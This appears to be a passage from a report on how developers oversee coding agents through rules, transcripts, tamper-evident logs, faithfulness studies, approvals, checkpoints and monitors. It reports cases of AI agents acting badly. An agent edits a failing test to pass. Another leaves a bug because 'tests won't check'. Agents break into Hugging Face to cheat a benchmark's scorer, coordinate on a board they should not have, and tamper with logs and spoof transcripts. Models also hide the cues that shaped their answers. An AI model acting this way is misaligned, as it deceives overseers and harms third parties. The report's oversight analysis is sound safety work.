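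The six old requests also make a good trial of the new test. The developer restores the repository to its state before each request and runs the agent four times with the test and four times without it. The agent might deliver an incomplete file in 13 of the 24 runs without the test and in 1 of the 24 with it. The trial should measure the behaviour that prompted the correction, because a change this specific may not show up in the overall success rate. The trial covers only six tasks, however often the developer repeats them, and Khatri's simulations showed that adding tasks helps much more than adding repeats.

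Gloaguen and colleagues measured a cost of roughly $1.30 per task for Claude Code with an older model. At that rate, those 48 runs would cost a little over $60. If each incomplete file wastes half an hour, six in three months add up to 12 hours a year. Preventing twelve out of thirteen would save about 11 of those hours, which is well worth the two hours it takes to write a test.

The trial should include some requests that the agent handled correctly, in case the correction makes it handle them wrongly. For example, one of the 40 runs might be an export that the developer wanted without cancelled orders. The new test would fail on that export, and the agent might put the cancelled orders back to make the test pass, so the developer has to limit the test to exports that should be complete. If colleagues use different agents, each agent needs its own trial, because Dhuri's clash affected only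 one of the four agents.

Finally, the team should remove rules that do nothing. Keeping a test that always passes takes little effort, but every line in CLAUDE.md takes up space in every session. The developer can delete a line, rerun the tasks that prompted it, and leave it out if the old behaviour doesn't return. A good time to try this is when the team switches to a new model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that teams keep standing text only if it is useful enough to justify loading it in every session, and that they maintain it like configuration.

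Outdated rules can do more harm than having no rules. Dhuri reports a study by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices, even though the code had since changed. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests failed in 17 of those. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. So agents can follow a file even when they shouldn't, and whether an added sentence helps depends a good deal on what it asks for.

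### Mining old sessions for rules

The procedure so far starts from one complaint, but a developer can also have a language model read all their old sessions, list the corrections they keep typing, and propose a standing instruction for each. Tang and colleagues suggest running their extraction method continuously on live sessions, and mention Claude Code's `/insights` command as an early step toward this. The evidence for this practice comes from individual accounts such as Sumner's, in which a person read the output and changed the rules as problems appeared. These accounts don't compare later sessions with and without the new rules, so they can't show how many corrections the rules prevented.

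The idea is plausible because complaints repeat. Tang and colleagues looked at pairs of consecutive sessions that both contained a problem, and found that every symptom was more likely than usual in the second session if it had appeared in the first. The effect was strongest for malformed commands, which were 4.1 times as likely as usual, compared with 1.6 times for faulty code. Standing instructions suit malformed commands well, because the agent often lacks a simple fact about the machine, such as which version of a shell it runs.

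The main objection is that a model that writes a lesson after every complaint will accumulate bad rules. It may draw a lesson from bad luck, as in Nakayashiki's experiment, where a note about one chance failure led later sessions to choose the worse tool. It may also make a temporary request permanent, since developers' corrections include changes of mind. "Skip the tests" might be sensible on the evening of a release and harmful a week later. Each new rule also makes a clash like Dhuri's more likely, and a model that adds rules automatically won't necessarily delete old ones.

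The model-written files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested give this objection some indirect support, because they raised costs without improving results. But those files mostly described the repository, and a file of lessons from real sessions might do better. A cautious team would treat each mined rule as a proposal, link it to the sessions behind it, and test it like any other correction. If the model can trace a proposal to only one session, the evidence is usually too weak to make it a rule.

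### When to make no correction

Many disagreements require only a fix to the code, and some don't require even that. If a problem has happened once and did little damage, a general rule will probably cause more trouble than it prevents. The same is true when the developer can't tell why the agent acted as it did, which is common in recorded sessions. The developer can fix the code, make a note and wait for a second case, which may also reveal the cause. But if the damage is irreversible, such as a deleted database, a permission limit is justified after a single incident.

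Matters of taste are often best left alone. A developer who would have named a function differently can rename it or accept the name. If the whole team shares a preference about layout, an automatic formatter can enforce it without adding to anyone's instructions. If colleagues disagree, a standing instruction gives the agent only one side's view, and the others will start correcting the agent.

Sometimes the agent was right. The developer may have complained about code that works, or judged a choice without reading about the earlier failure that led to it. A rule written after such a complaint would make the agent do worse next time. The agent may also have followed a badly worded instruction in a defensible way, as Codex CLI did with Dhuri's idempotency keys. Rewriting that instruction would remove the clash, but adding another one that tells the agent to add fewer features would not.

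## Whether the transcript is complete and its stated reasons are true

A developer who misreads a transcript will probably correct the wrong thing. Choosing a correction therefore relies on the argument that reading a transcript shows what the agent decided and why. That argument has four premises:

1. The transcript contains everything relevant to the agent's decisions.
2. Nobody has changed it since the run.
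3. The reasons the agent gives are the ones that drove its actions.
4. Where the agent mentions no decision, it made none.

None of these is true in general. The problems affect what a reader can learn about the agent's reasons more than what they can learn about its actions.

### Reasoning that the transcript leaves out

Most current coding agents use models that write a chain of thought, text in which the model works through the problem before sending a message or calling a tool. Developers who use commercial models usually can't read it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 the field is empty by default. The response still includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the harness sends back to Anthropic so that the model can continue from it.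 In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his Claude Code log to read the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. As of May 2026, OpenAI also provided summaries instead of raw reasoning, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

An empty reasoning field doesn't mean the agent acted without thinking. The developer pays for hidden reasoning, so the bill can show that there was some, but not what it contained.

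A summary may also omit the sentence a reviewer needs. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose raw reasoning is public. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags in NodeBB, a forum program, for privileged users. At step 28 it wrote, "Should system tags be case-sensitive? Probably exact." But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing LOCKED. A summary of the main ideas could easily leave out those two short sentences.

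Researchers also work with incomplete transcripts. SWE-chat (Baumann et al.) has reasoning traces for only about 6,600 of its almost 18,000 sessions. These are the sessions in which the model's extended thinking was on, so they aren't a random sample.

### Gaps in telemetry, context and side effects

A company that oversees many developers may not collect their transcript files. It may instead rely on telemetry, which is records that each developer's program sends to a central server. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how a security team set this up. The records include the name of each tool, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and whether a person approved it. But Claude Code sends telemetry only if someone turns it on, and by default the telemetry leaves out the prompts and the tools' arguments. For the order export, the default records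 would show that an edit succeeded, but not that it removed customers.

Telemetry can still be incomplete after someone changes the defaults. Anthropic documents separate settings for including prompts, tool details and tool content in Claude Code's traces, a more detailed form of telemetry. Even with all of them on, Claude Code cuts values at 60 KB unless someone changes the limit, marking the cut and giving the original length. It also records no output for calls that raise an error, which are often the ones a reviewer most wants to read. A reviewer who finds something odd in the telemetry should ask for the local transcript before Claude Code deletes it.

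Even a record of every event may not show what was in the agent's context at a given moment, because compaction may have removed earlier instructions. A reader who has only the main file also misses the subagents' work. SWE-chat includes subagents' transcripts only where the agent program supports recording them. When a subagent's transcript is missing, a reader may mistake a thorough search for a careless one.

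Commands can also do things they don't print. If an agent runs a setup script that changes ten files, the transcript may contain only the script's name and the word "done". The diff would show changes to files in the repository, but not changes to settings elsewhere on the machine.

### How a hash-chained log works

Local transcripts are text files that anyone with access can edit. This hardly matters to a developer reading their own sessions, but it matters more when a customer asks a supplier what an agent did with the customer's data, because the supplier holds the only record.

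Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Changing any character of the text gives a different fingerprint. If $e_i$ is the log's entry number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the fingerprint of each entry is

$$F_i = H(F_{i-1}, e_i).$$

Each fingerprint therefore depends on its own entry and on the previous fingerprint. The table shows three entries from the order export, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones.

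| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit `exporter.py` to skip customers without an address | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Run the tests: 14 pass, 1 fails | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | Edit the failing test to expect 2 rows | b40a | 19d3 |

If someone changes entry 2 to "15 pass", its fingerprint becomes, say, 5f62, but entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, b40a, so anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. They would also notice if entry 2 were deleted, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose fingerprint is 7c1e.

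But a person who controls the whole file can delete entry 2 and recompute the fingerprint of entry 3 from 7c1e. The two remaining entries form a valid chain in which the agent edited the exporter and then a test, with no sign that the test had failed. Help Net Security makes this point about deleted entries, but the same method would hide an altered one. The chain proves that no entry was altered only if the reader can compare the last fingerprint with a copy that the log's owner couldn't change.

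An outside party, called a witness, can keep that copy by regularly storing the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. A witness that had stored "3 entries, 19d3" would expose the two-entry version. Kuan plans to sell a witness service, so he has a financial interest in the idea, but any party outside the owner's control could be the witness. For example, a client could ask for the two values by email at the end of each day.

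A witness can't detect that an entry is missing if it was already missing at the witness's first visit. If the recording program never logged the failed test, entry 3 would follow entry 1 from the start, and every check would succeed. A chain also can't restore lost logs, such as those missing after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. To protect secrets and personal data, Halo-record stores hashes and redacted summaries of the values an agent used, so a reviewer who wants to judge an edit still needs the transcript or the diff.

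### Testing whether stated reasons are faithful

Stated reasoning is faithful if it reports the considerations that actually shaped the action, whether or not they are correct. The order-export agent's guess about test accounts may be wrong but still be the real reason it skipped those customers. The guess could also be correct without having influenced the edit.

Researchers can't observe a model's real reasons directly, so they give it a reason to change its answer and check whether it reports that reason. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and others used this method on reasoning models in 2025. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), the models mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases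 where they used it. This figure is second-hand, the models are now out of date, and the rate may well have varied between them.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to agents in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models opinion questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue about the user's views. The cue was worded the same whether it appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They counted the reasoning as disclosing the cue's influence only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer, not if it merely mentioned the user's views.

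Let $a$ be the share of answers that followed the cue, and $v$ the share of those whose reasoning disclosed it. The share of answers that followed the cue without disclosure is then

$$u = a(1 - v).$$

For example, if half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those disclose it, 20% of all answers follow it without disclosing it. In the experiment, $a$ was between 0.43 and 0.58 for all models combined, depending on where the cue appeared and how directly it stated the preference.

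Every model disclosed the cue's influence less often when the cue came from a tool, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. The share of answers that followed the cue without disclosure, $u$, was also higher for tool cues in every model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in $u$ by at most 7 points. A second model judge counted more disclosures for every model than the first, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the overall pattern was the same.

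This matters for coding because agents learn most of what they know about a project from tool results. A comment in an old file that recommends a library might influence an agent that never mentions the comment. But the experiment was about opinions, so its rates may not apply to code.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tests whether written reasons affect actions, using 400 choices between two actions in text-based household tasks. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale, the original model followed it in 81.75% of cases, so the text strongly affected its choices. After the model was trained to compare actions, it followed the wrong rationale in only 28.25% of cases. The trained model chose correctly 86.50% of the time when it wrote its own rationale and 80.75% of the time when it wrote none, so it must have chosen correctly both ways in at least two thirds of the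 cases. In those cases it didn't need the rationale, even if the rationale was sensible.

### False claims in coding runs

The most detailed evidence on coding comes from the study that found the NodeBB case. Wang and colleagues recorded 400 runs by four open-weight models on SWE-bench Pro and checked the claims in their reasoning in four steps:

1. A language model extracts every claim about the task that someone could check, such as what a function returns.
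2. An agent compares each claim with the original code and the documentation, without seeing whether the run succeeded.
3. For each failed run, a researcher repairs the code by hand and looks for false claims connected to the defects.
4. The researchers replay the run up to just before submission, send a message correcting one of those claims, and ask the agent to revise its work.

The reasoning contained an average of 191 checkable claims per run, and at least 9.6% of them were false. False claims also appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs, which often succeeded anyway because the agent noticed the mistake later or because its code didn't depend on the claim. A reader therefore can't infer much about whether the code works from one false claim.

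The researchers traced at least one defect to a false claim in 127 of the 188 failed runs. When they corrected one claim at a time, the agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 replays (89.0%). Only 21 of those replays solved the whole task, partly because other defects remained.

The replays don't quite support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the false claims caused the defects, because the correction came after the agent had written the code. An agent that learns the customers it left out are real will probably restore them to the export, even if it left them out for a reason other than guessing they were test accounts. The researchers restarted the agent this late so they could compare the old and new code, since an earlier restart might have produced completely different code. Testing whether the false claims caused the defects would require replays from before the agent wrote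 the code.

The replays show that false claims are good places to look for defects, whatever caused the edit. But each failed run contained about 25 false claims, and only about one of them was connected to a defect, so a reader who can see the reasoning should begin with the claims that the final code depends on.

### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

Tests with planted hints may make stated reasoning look less reliable than it is in difficult work, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Korbak and others for the claim that models tend to write out their reasoning when a task requires several steps. A model tracing a bug through four files, for example, needs intermediate results, and writing them down makes them available for the next step. The written reasoning might still omit something that influenced the model,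 but it would be hard to omit all the steps that led to the answer.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, also says that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. In one of the coding runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was adding a missing array function to qutebrowser, a web browser, in a way that made the function itself turn up when a page looped over an array. It left the problem in place because "tests won't check", and the run passed. An attentive reviewer would find the defect in the code, but only the reasoning shows that the agent had noticed it.

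OpenAI also warned that this advantage may be fragile. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models, meaning that a monitor was less able to detect the model's behaviour from its reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

The reply is convincing for hard problems and for readers who have the raw reasoning. But an ordinary developer using a commercial agent can often see only the agent's messages, and many of the decisions that developers dislike aren't hard. Choosing an empty cell over the word "none" takes no intermediate steps, so the model doesn't need to write about the choice.

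### Decisions that the agent never mentions

Suppose the shop's developer asks for a command that writes today's orders to a CSV file, a plain-text table. The agent reports "Added the export command" and submits this invented function:

```python
def export_today(path):
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        out = csv.writer(f)
        for order in load_orders():
            if order.created.date() == date.today():
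                out.writerow([order.id, order.total])
```

The code does what the developer asked, but it also settles several questions that the request left open.

| Part of the code | What it settles | A reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| `open(path, "w")` | A second export replaces the first | Stop if the file already exists |
| `load_orders()` with no filter for status | Cancelled orders count as orders | Include only paid orders |
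| `date.today()` | The server's clock defines "today" | Use the shop's time zone |
| `writerow` for orders only | The file has no column names | Write a header row first |

Opening a file with `"w"` is the usual way to write one in Python, so a model can produce that line without considering alternatives. It is still a decision, but even a complete and faithful chain of thought might not mention it.

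A reviewer can find such decisions by asking, for each thing the code does, which sentence of the request or fact about the project requires it. If the rest of the shop's software already uses the server's clock, that choice is settled. If nothing requires overwriting the file, the agent made a decision, and the reviewer can work out the alternative and ask whether the developer would have preferred it. Running the command twice would also reveal the overwriting, but the reviewer would have to think of trying that.

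Wang and colleagues suggest a related comparison for future tools. A tool could trace each change back to the reasoning to find edits that the agent never discussed, like the rewritten test in the original order export, and trace each conclusion forward to the code to find work that the agent planned but didn't finish. In a run on Open Library, a book catalogue, DeepSeek-V3.2 listed a function among those it had to move to a new file. It deleted the function from the old file and imported it from the new one, but never added it to the new file.

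The reviewer should search the whole transcript before calling a decision unstated, because the statement may be far from the edit. In one 63-step run, Qwen3.6 described in its first step, before running any command, how it would change the program's cache.

When a developer asks an agent why it made a choice, the agent writes a new explanation after the code exists, and Ullrich and colleagues warn that generated explanations may be incomplete or inaccurate. Anthropic says that on several current Claude models, a request for the model's internal reasoning may also be refused. It is more useful to ask which parts of the code the developer's original request didn't determine, because the developer can check the answer against that request.

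### What each kind of evidence supports

Tool calls and their results are the best evidence of what happened in a run. They can't establish why the agent acted, but they can rule out some explanations. Ullrich and colleagues describe a project in which agents translated more than a million lines of COBOL, an old business programming language, into Java, looking up the old code in a searchable graph. If the new program behaves differently, the agent may have overlooked a rule, misinterpreted it, or implemented it wrongly. If a complete record shows that the agent never retrieved the code containing the rule, it can't have misinterpreted that code, and the developer can start by checking the agent's instructions for looking up code. If the agent did retrieve it, misinterpretation and faulty implementation both remain possible, and the agent's messages may help the developer decide which to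 test first.

For the order export with the missing customers, the evidence supports some statements much better than others.

| Statement | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left out customers without an address | The edit and the diff | Strong |
| It changed the test after the test had failed | The order of the entries | Strong if nobody altered the record |
| It never looked at the customer data | No such call by the agent or a subagent | Strong if the record is complete |
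| It left the customers out because it took them for test accounts | Its message in round 2 | A hypothesis that a replay could test |
| It considered an empty cell and rejected it | None | Unsupported |

A developer can safely write in a review that the agent guessed these were test accounts and then left them out, but would need a replay to say that the guess was the reason.

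## Whether transcript review is enough for long runs

A developer who starts an agent in the evening and reads its transcript the next morning assumes that reading afterwards is adequate oversight, because they can still find and correct any decision they disagree with. This requires someone to read enough of the transcript and recognise a bad decision while it can still be undone. Short runs often meet these conditions, but long runs do so less often, even if the transcript is complete and accurate.

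### How much anyone can read

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face then had to work out from logs what the agents had done. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

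A person reading one action a minute would need 12.2 days without a break to read all the agents' actions, or about 37 eight-hour days. The agents took an average of 2.7 actions a minute, so three people would have had to read around the clock to keep up.

A minute per action may be an overestimate. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed and led nowhere, and a reader can skip a failed command in seconds once they know it doesn't matter. Hugging Face also grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, but reading those at a minute each would still take 13 working days.

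According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used language-model agents to go through the whole log, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. The disclosure is good evidence that models can read such a log quickly, but it gives no error rate, so it is not good evidence that their analysis is accurate.

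Hugging Face could date the first and last recovered actions to the minute, but there may have been more than the 17,600 actions it was "able to recover". When it published the disclosure on July 16, it didn't know which model had driven the attack. It later inferred that the agents' goal was to steal the benchmark's solutions.

A second group of readers had access to OpenAI's side of the record. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they weren't supposed to have. If the three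 investigators had divided those messages among themselves and read nothing else for six eight-hour days, they would have had about seven seconds per message.

According to noze's summary, the investigators concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents had a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Both groups agreed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face in order to cheat, but disagreed about what the agents were looking for. The investigators' view is probably better because they studied the agents' reasoning and messages, although stated reasons can be misleading too.

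More reading time wouldn't have removed every doubt. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs and that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Reviewers may not be able to detect a faked transcript by reading it closely unless they have a separate record that the agents couldn't change. OpenAI also chose the days in scope, July 7 to 13, and what to redact. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

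Ordinary development runs are much smaller and rarely contain fake records. A developer can usually manage the volume by selecting passages or having a model search for specific behaviour. Both methods depend on knowing what to look for, and for silent decisions nobody may know that in advance.

### Whether the reader recognises a bad choice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. Many found the agent's code hard to judge because they hadn't written it. One developer, who only wanted to change a font size, spent quite a while working out the code first.

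Another developer had shipped a feature in Go, which they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". That is more than most reviewers read, but reading everything doesn't help much if the reader can't tell what the alternatives were. Someone so new to Go could easily miss a choice that an experienced Go programmer would reject.

Developers also felt they had to review the code again after every fix, because the agent might have changed something else. Suppose an agent writes 600 lines and the developer asks for three fixes. Rereading everything after each fix brings the total to 2,400 lines. Reading only a diff against the last reviewed version reduces that total, and the transcript shows which tests the agent ran after each fix. But a small edit can change how untouched code behaves, so the developer may have good reason to reread more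 than the diff.

To save time, the developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of its work, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. Each of these shortcuts can hide decisions. For example, the plan may leave implementation choices open, and the tests may not cover the developers' preferences.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Most of the developers gave agents small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues say made later review easier. The problems would probably be worse after a long run.

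The larger survey by Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In it, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Only 20% said they logged or audited the agent's actions, though many of the others probably had transcripts on their own machines. The 20% figure therefore seems to measure how many developers treat transcripts as part of their oversight, and some of those developers may never read the logs they keep.

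### Whether a better display helps

Some of the difficulty may come from the format, because a transcript lists decisions in the order they happened, scattered among routine steps. Suh and colleagues built Atlas to show a run as a tree. The root is the research goal, and each node is one turn of the agent's work. Branches show the paths the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and each ruled-out path includes the agent's reason. Selecting a node opens a card describing what the agent did, why, and what it produced.

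In a test of Atlas, 14 researchers each submitted two research questions, and an agent worked on each question for an average of 84 minutes. The researchers then spent 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and 20 minutes reviewing the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a file viewer. The ordinary workspace also contained the complete transcript, including the paths the agent had deferred or ruled out, so any difference between the two should come mainly from how the information was arranged.

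Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary workspace, and all 14 preferred it for this purpose. Their median workload score was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 with the ordinary workspace. Three participants, however, preferred the ordinary workspace for keeping track of where they were.

All of these results are participants' ratings. Suh and colleagues didn't count how many errors or unwelcome decisions people found, and they acknowledge that the study doesn't show Atlas makes checking more accurate. A clear display can make people feel better informed without helping them catch more mistakes.

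The closest thing to a detected error came from one of six participants who kept using Atlas for about a week. This participant had concluded from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. A future trial could plant similar discrepancies and count how many of them people find with each display.

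The tree may also leave out the decisions that are hardest to find. In an invented example in the paper, a researcher doubts a result because the agent scored answers as correct only if they matched the expected wording exactly. He uses the tree to find the right experiment, then discovers the scoring rule by opening the experiment's code and results. An agent that never considered another way of scoring wouldn't have recorded an alternative for the tree to show.

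Long runs bring back the volume problem. The runs in the trial contained an average of 28 deferred or ruled-out options. At that rate, a 19-hour run would contain almost 400, and the developer would again have to choose which ones to read.

### What later reading can still undo

If an agent picks a poor function name, or leaves customers out of an export that nobody has opened, the developer can correct it the next morning. The fix takes time, and the developer may also have to redo work the agent built on the mistake. If the agent has emailed customers or deleted the only copy of their records, reviewing the transcript afterward can help explain the damage but can't prevent it.

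The July incident was a severe case of late transcript review. The attack ended on July 13, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't realise until July 20 that the Hugging Face breach was part of the incident it was already investigating. OpenAI had the evidence because it had run the agents on its own infrastructure, but the evidence didn't help while nobody had connected it to the breach.

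Reviewing transcripts after the damage is done could still help prevent later incidents, but that is a different goal from overseeing the run in which the damage happened. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, to find out what drove the agents' behaviour and how training and deployment produced it.

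An action can also become harder to undo as time passes. The developer can easily replace an incomplete export at seven in the morning, but by ten an accountant may have used it to send invoices. A change to how a database stores addresses is easy to roll back until customers start entering new ones. The developer therefore needs to read the transcript before anyone starts to rely on the result, which may happen well before the developer opens it.

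Developers can move that deadline by having the agent work on a copy of the database, save emails as drafts, and put deleted files in a holding folder. Nobody uses the results until the developer has reviewed them. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. These measures take some work to set up, but they make reading the transcript afterwards adequate for many more decisions.

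### Approval, checkpoints and live monitoring

Developers need to decide on any actions that remain irreversible before the agent takes them. Usually the agent stops and asks for approval, which works only if it asks rarely. If the agent in Young's 29-hour session had asked before each of its 4,038 tool calls, Young would have had to answer a request every 26 seconds on average. In an overnight run, even one request can cause a long delay, because an agent that asks at 11 p.m. may wait until 8 a.m. for an answer.

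People soon stop reading approval requests that come frequently. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Careful code reviewers did only slightly better than the others, and the difference could be due to chance. Respondents who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without looking closely.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people review agents' actions more closely. Among respondents who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

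Respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to allow four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without checking. They may just be more careful, but a diff also gives them something concrete to judge, and an approval request could do the same. "Delete 41,000 customer records" is easier to refuse than a database command the developer has to decipher. Since hard-to-reverse damage is rare in recorded sessions, a team could probably require approval for only a short list of actions, keeping requests rare enough that developers would read them.

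Reversible decisions mostly cost wasted work, and checkpoints can limit it. At a checkpoint, the developer reviews what the agent has decided since the last one. Suppose each check takes $c$ hours of the developer's time, the agent makes $\lambda$ serious wrong choices per hour, and every hour of work that follows a wrong choice costs the developer $w$ hours to put right. If the developer checks every $k$ hours, a wrong choice goes unnoticed for $k/2$ hours on average. The cost per hour of running is then

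$$C(k) = \frac{c}{k} + \frac{\lambda w k}{2},$$

and the interval with the lowest cost is

$$k^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda w}}.$$

If an agent makes one serious wrong choice every ten hours, the developer loses 15 minutes for each hour of misdirected work, and a check takes ten minutes, the best interval between checks is about 3.7 hours. If the developer also loses 20 minutes of concentration on other work with each interruption, $c$ rises to half an hour and the best interval to 6.3 hours. The numbers are invented, and the formula optimistically assumes that every check catches the wrong choice, but the example shows why constant checking is wasteful even when the agent's mistakes waste a lot of the developer's time.

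Checks can also be tied to events instead of set times. In the survey, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Respondents also often wanted check-ins related to problems they had experienced. For example, among those who had intervened because an agent changed too much, 59% wanted a check-in when it departed from its plan, compared with 34% of the others. A check just before the harness compacts the conversation also makes sense, because the developer can then make sure that important instructions survive.

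Live monitoring finds problems sooner but requires someone's attention throughout the run. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did it, relying instead on rough signs such as a run taking unusually long. Spotting a problem didn't always let them fix it. One developer couldn't get the agent back on track by redirecting it, and had to stop it, change the prompt and start over.

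More experienced users may interrupt the agent when needed instead of approving its actions in advance. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. That makes sense for a developer at the terminal, but nobody is there to interrupt an overnight run.

A language model can monitor the run instead without getting tired, but false alarms add up. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the calls in Young's session, it would raise about 40 false alarms, or one every 43 minutes. Someone also has to respond to real alarms. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the July intrusion, but the attackers had been moving through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes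 on any day of the week.

If nobody is on call, the monitor could pause the run. A mistaken pause delays the work until the developer resumes it in the morning, which is a much smaller loss than an unwanted deletion. More false alarms are therefore acceptable when the monitor checks for irreversible actions than when it flags ordinary design choices.

### Raising decisions before the agent makes them

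Many disagreements concern choices that the developer could have settled in advance if someone had asked. Aporia, the assistant described in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, is built around such questions:

1. The developer enters a goal, such as controlling who can see which parts of a submitted paper.
2. An agent reads the code and asks yes-or-no questions, five at a time. Each comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code.
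3. The answers go into a Decision Bank, a list that the developer can edit and extend.
4. For each decision, an agent writes a set of tests.
5. An agent implements the feature and runs the tests.

Because the developer states each preference first, a test for it exists before the code does.

In the study, 14 programmers each completed two 25-minute tasks on a web application for managing conference papers, one with Aporia and one with Claude Code. Both assistants used the same model. Afterwards, without looking at the code, the programmers described the rules their program enforced, and the researchers compared the descriptions with what the code did. The programmers got 12.1% of the rules they described wrong with Claude Code, and 4.7% with Aporia. One programmer wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, although the program let them open the paper's PDF.

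The programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and nine of the 14 said it had raised points they hadn't considered. With Claude Code, seven began to express doubts about their design only when they had to describe it in the survey.

The study measured whether programmers knew what their code did, not whether they would have found more decisions to reject. Still, they can hardly object to behaviour they don't know about. Programs written with Aporia still contained an average of 1.7 rules that the programmers hadn't mentioned, compared with 2.6 for Claude Code, and this difference could be due to chance. The study also doesn't show how much the questions, the Decision Bank and the tests each contributed. Participants rated the tests lowest, at 3.3 out of 5.

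Questions can become tiring too. In early trials, too many at once overwhelmed people, so Aporia shows five at a time. Four participants in the main study found some questions irrelevant, too detailed or too obvious. However, reported workload was about the same with both assistants. The questions also came while participants were already thinking about the design, when answering is less disruptive than it would be hours later.

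The harder problem is that some decisions only come up during a long run. A developer can't say in advance how to handle a library fault that the agent will discover overnight. The agent could choose a reversible option, add it to the Decision Bank as its own choice, and carry on. The developer would read those entries first the next morning. A lasting list of decisions might also keep the agent consistent. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had seen agents make an important technical decision, forget it, and make a different one hours later.

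The table shows how a developer might combine these methods for an invented overnight run on the shop's order system.

| Decision or event | When the developer deals with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether cancelled orders belong in the export | A question before the run | The developer knows the answer, and much of the work depends on it |
| How to store the new order data | A checkpoint after the first version | Later work builds on it |
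| Deleting old customer records | Approval before the action | The developer can't undo it |
| The agent repeats a failing command for 40 minutes | An automatic pause | A wrong pause costs only time |
| How a missing email address appears in the file | Transcript review, before anyone uses the file | It is quick to change |

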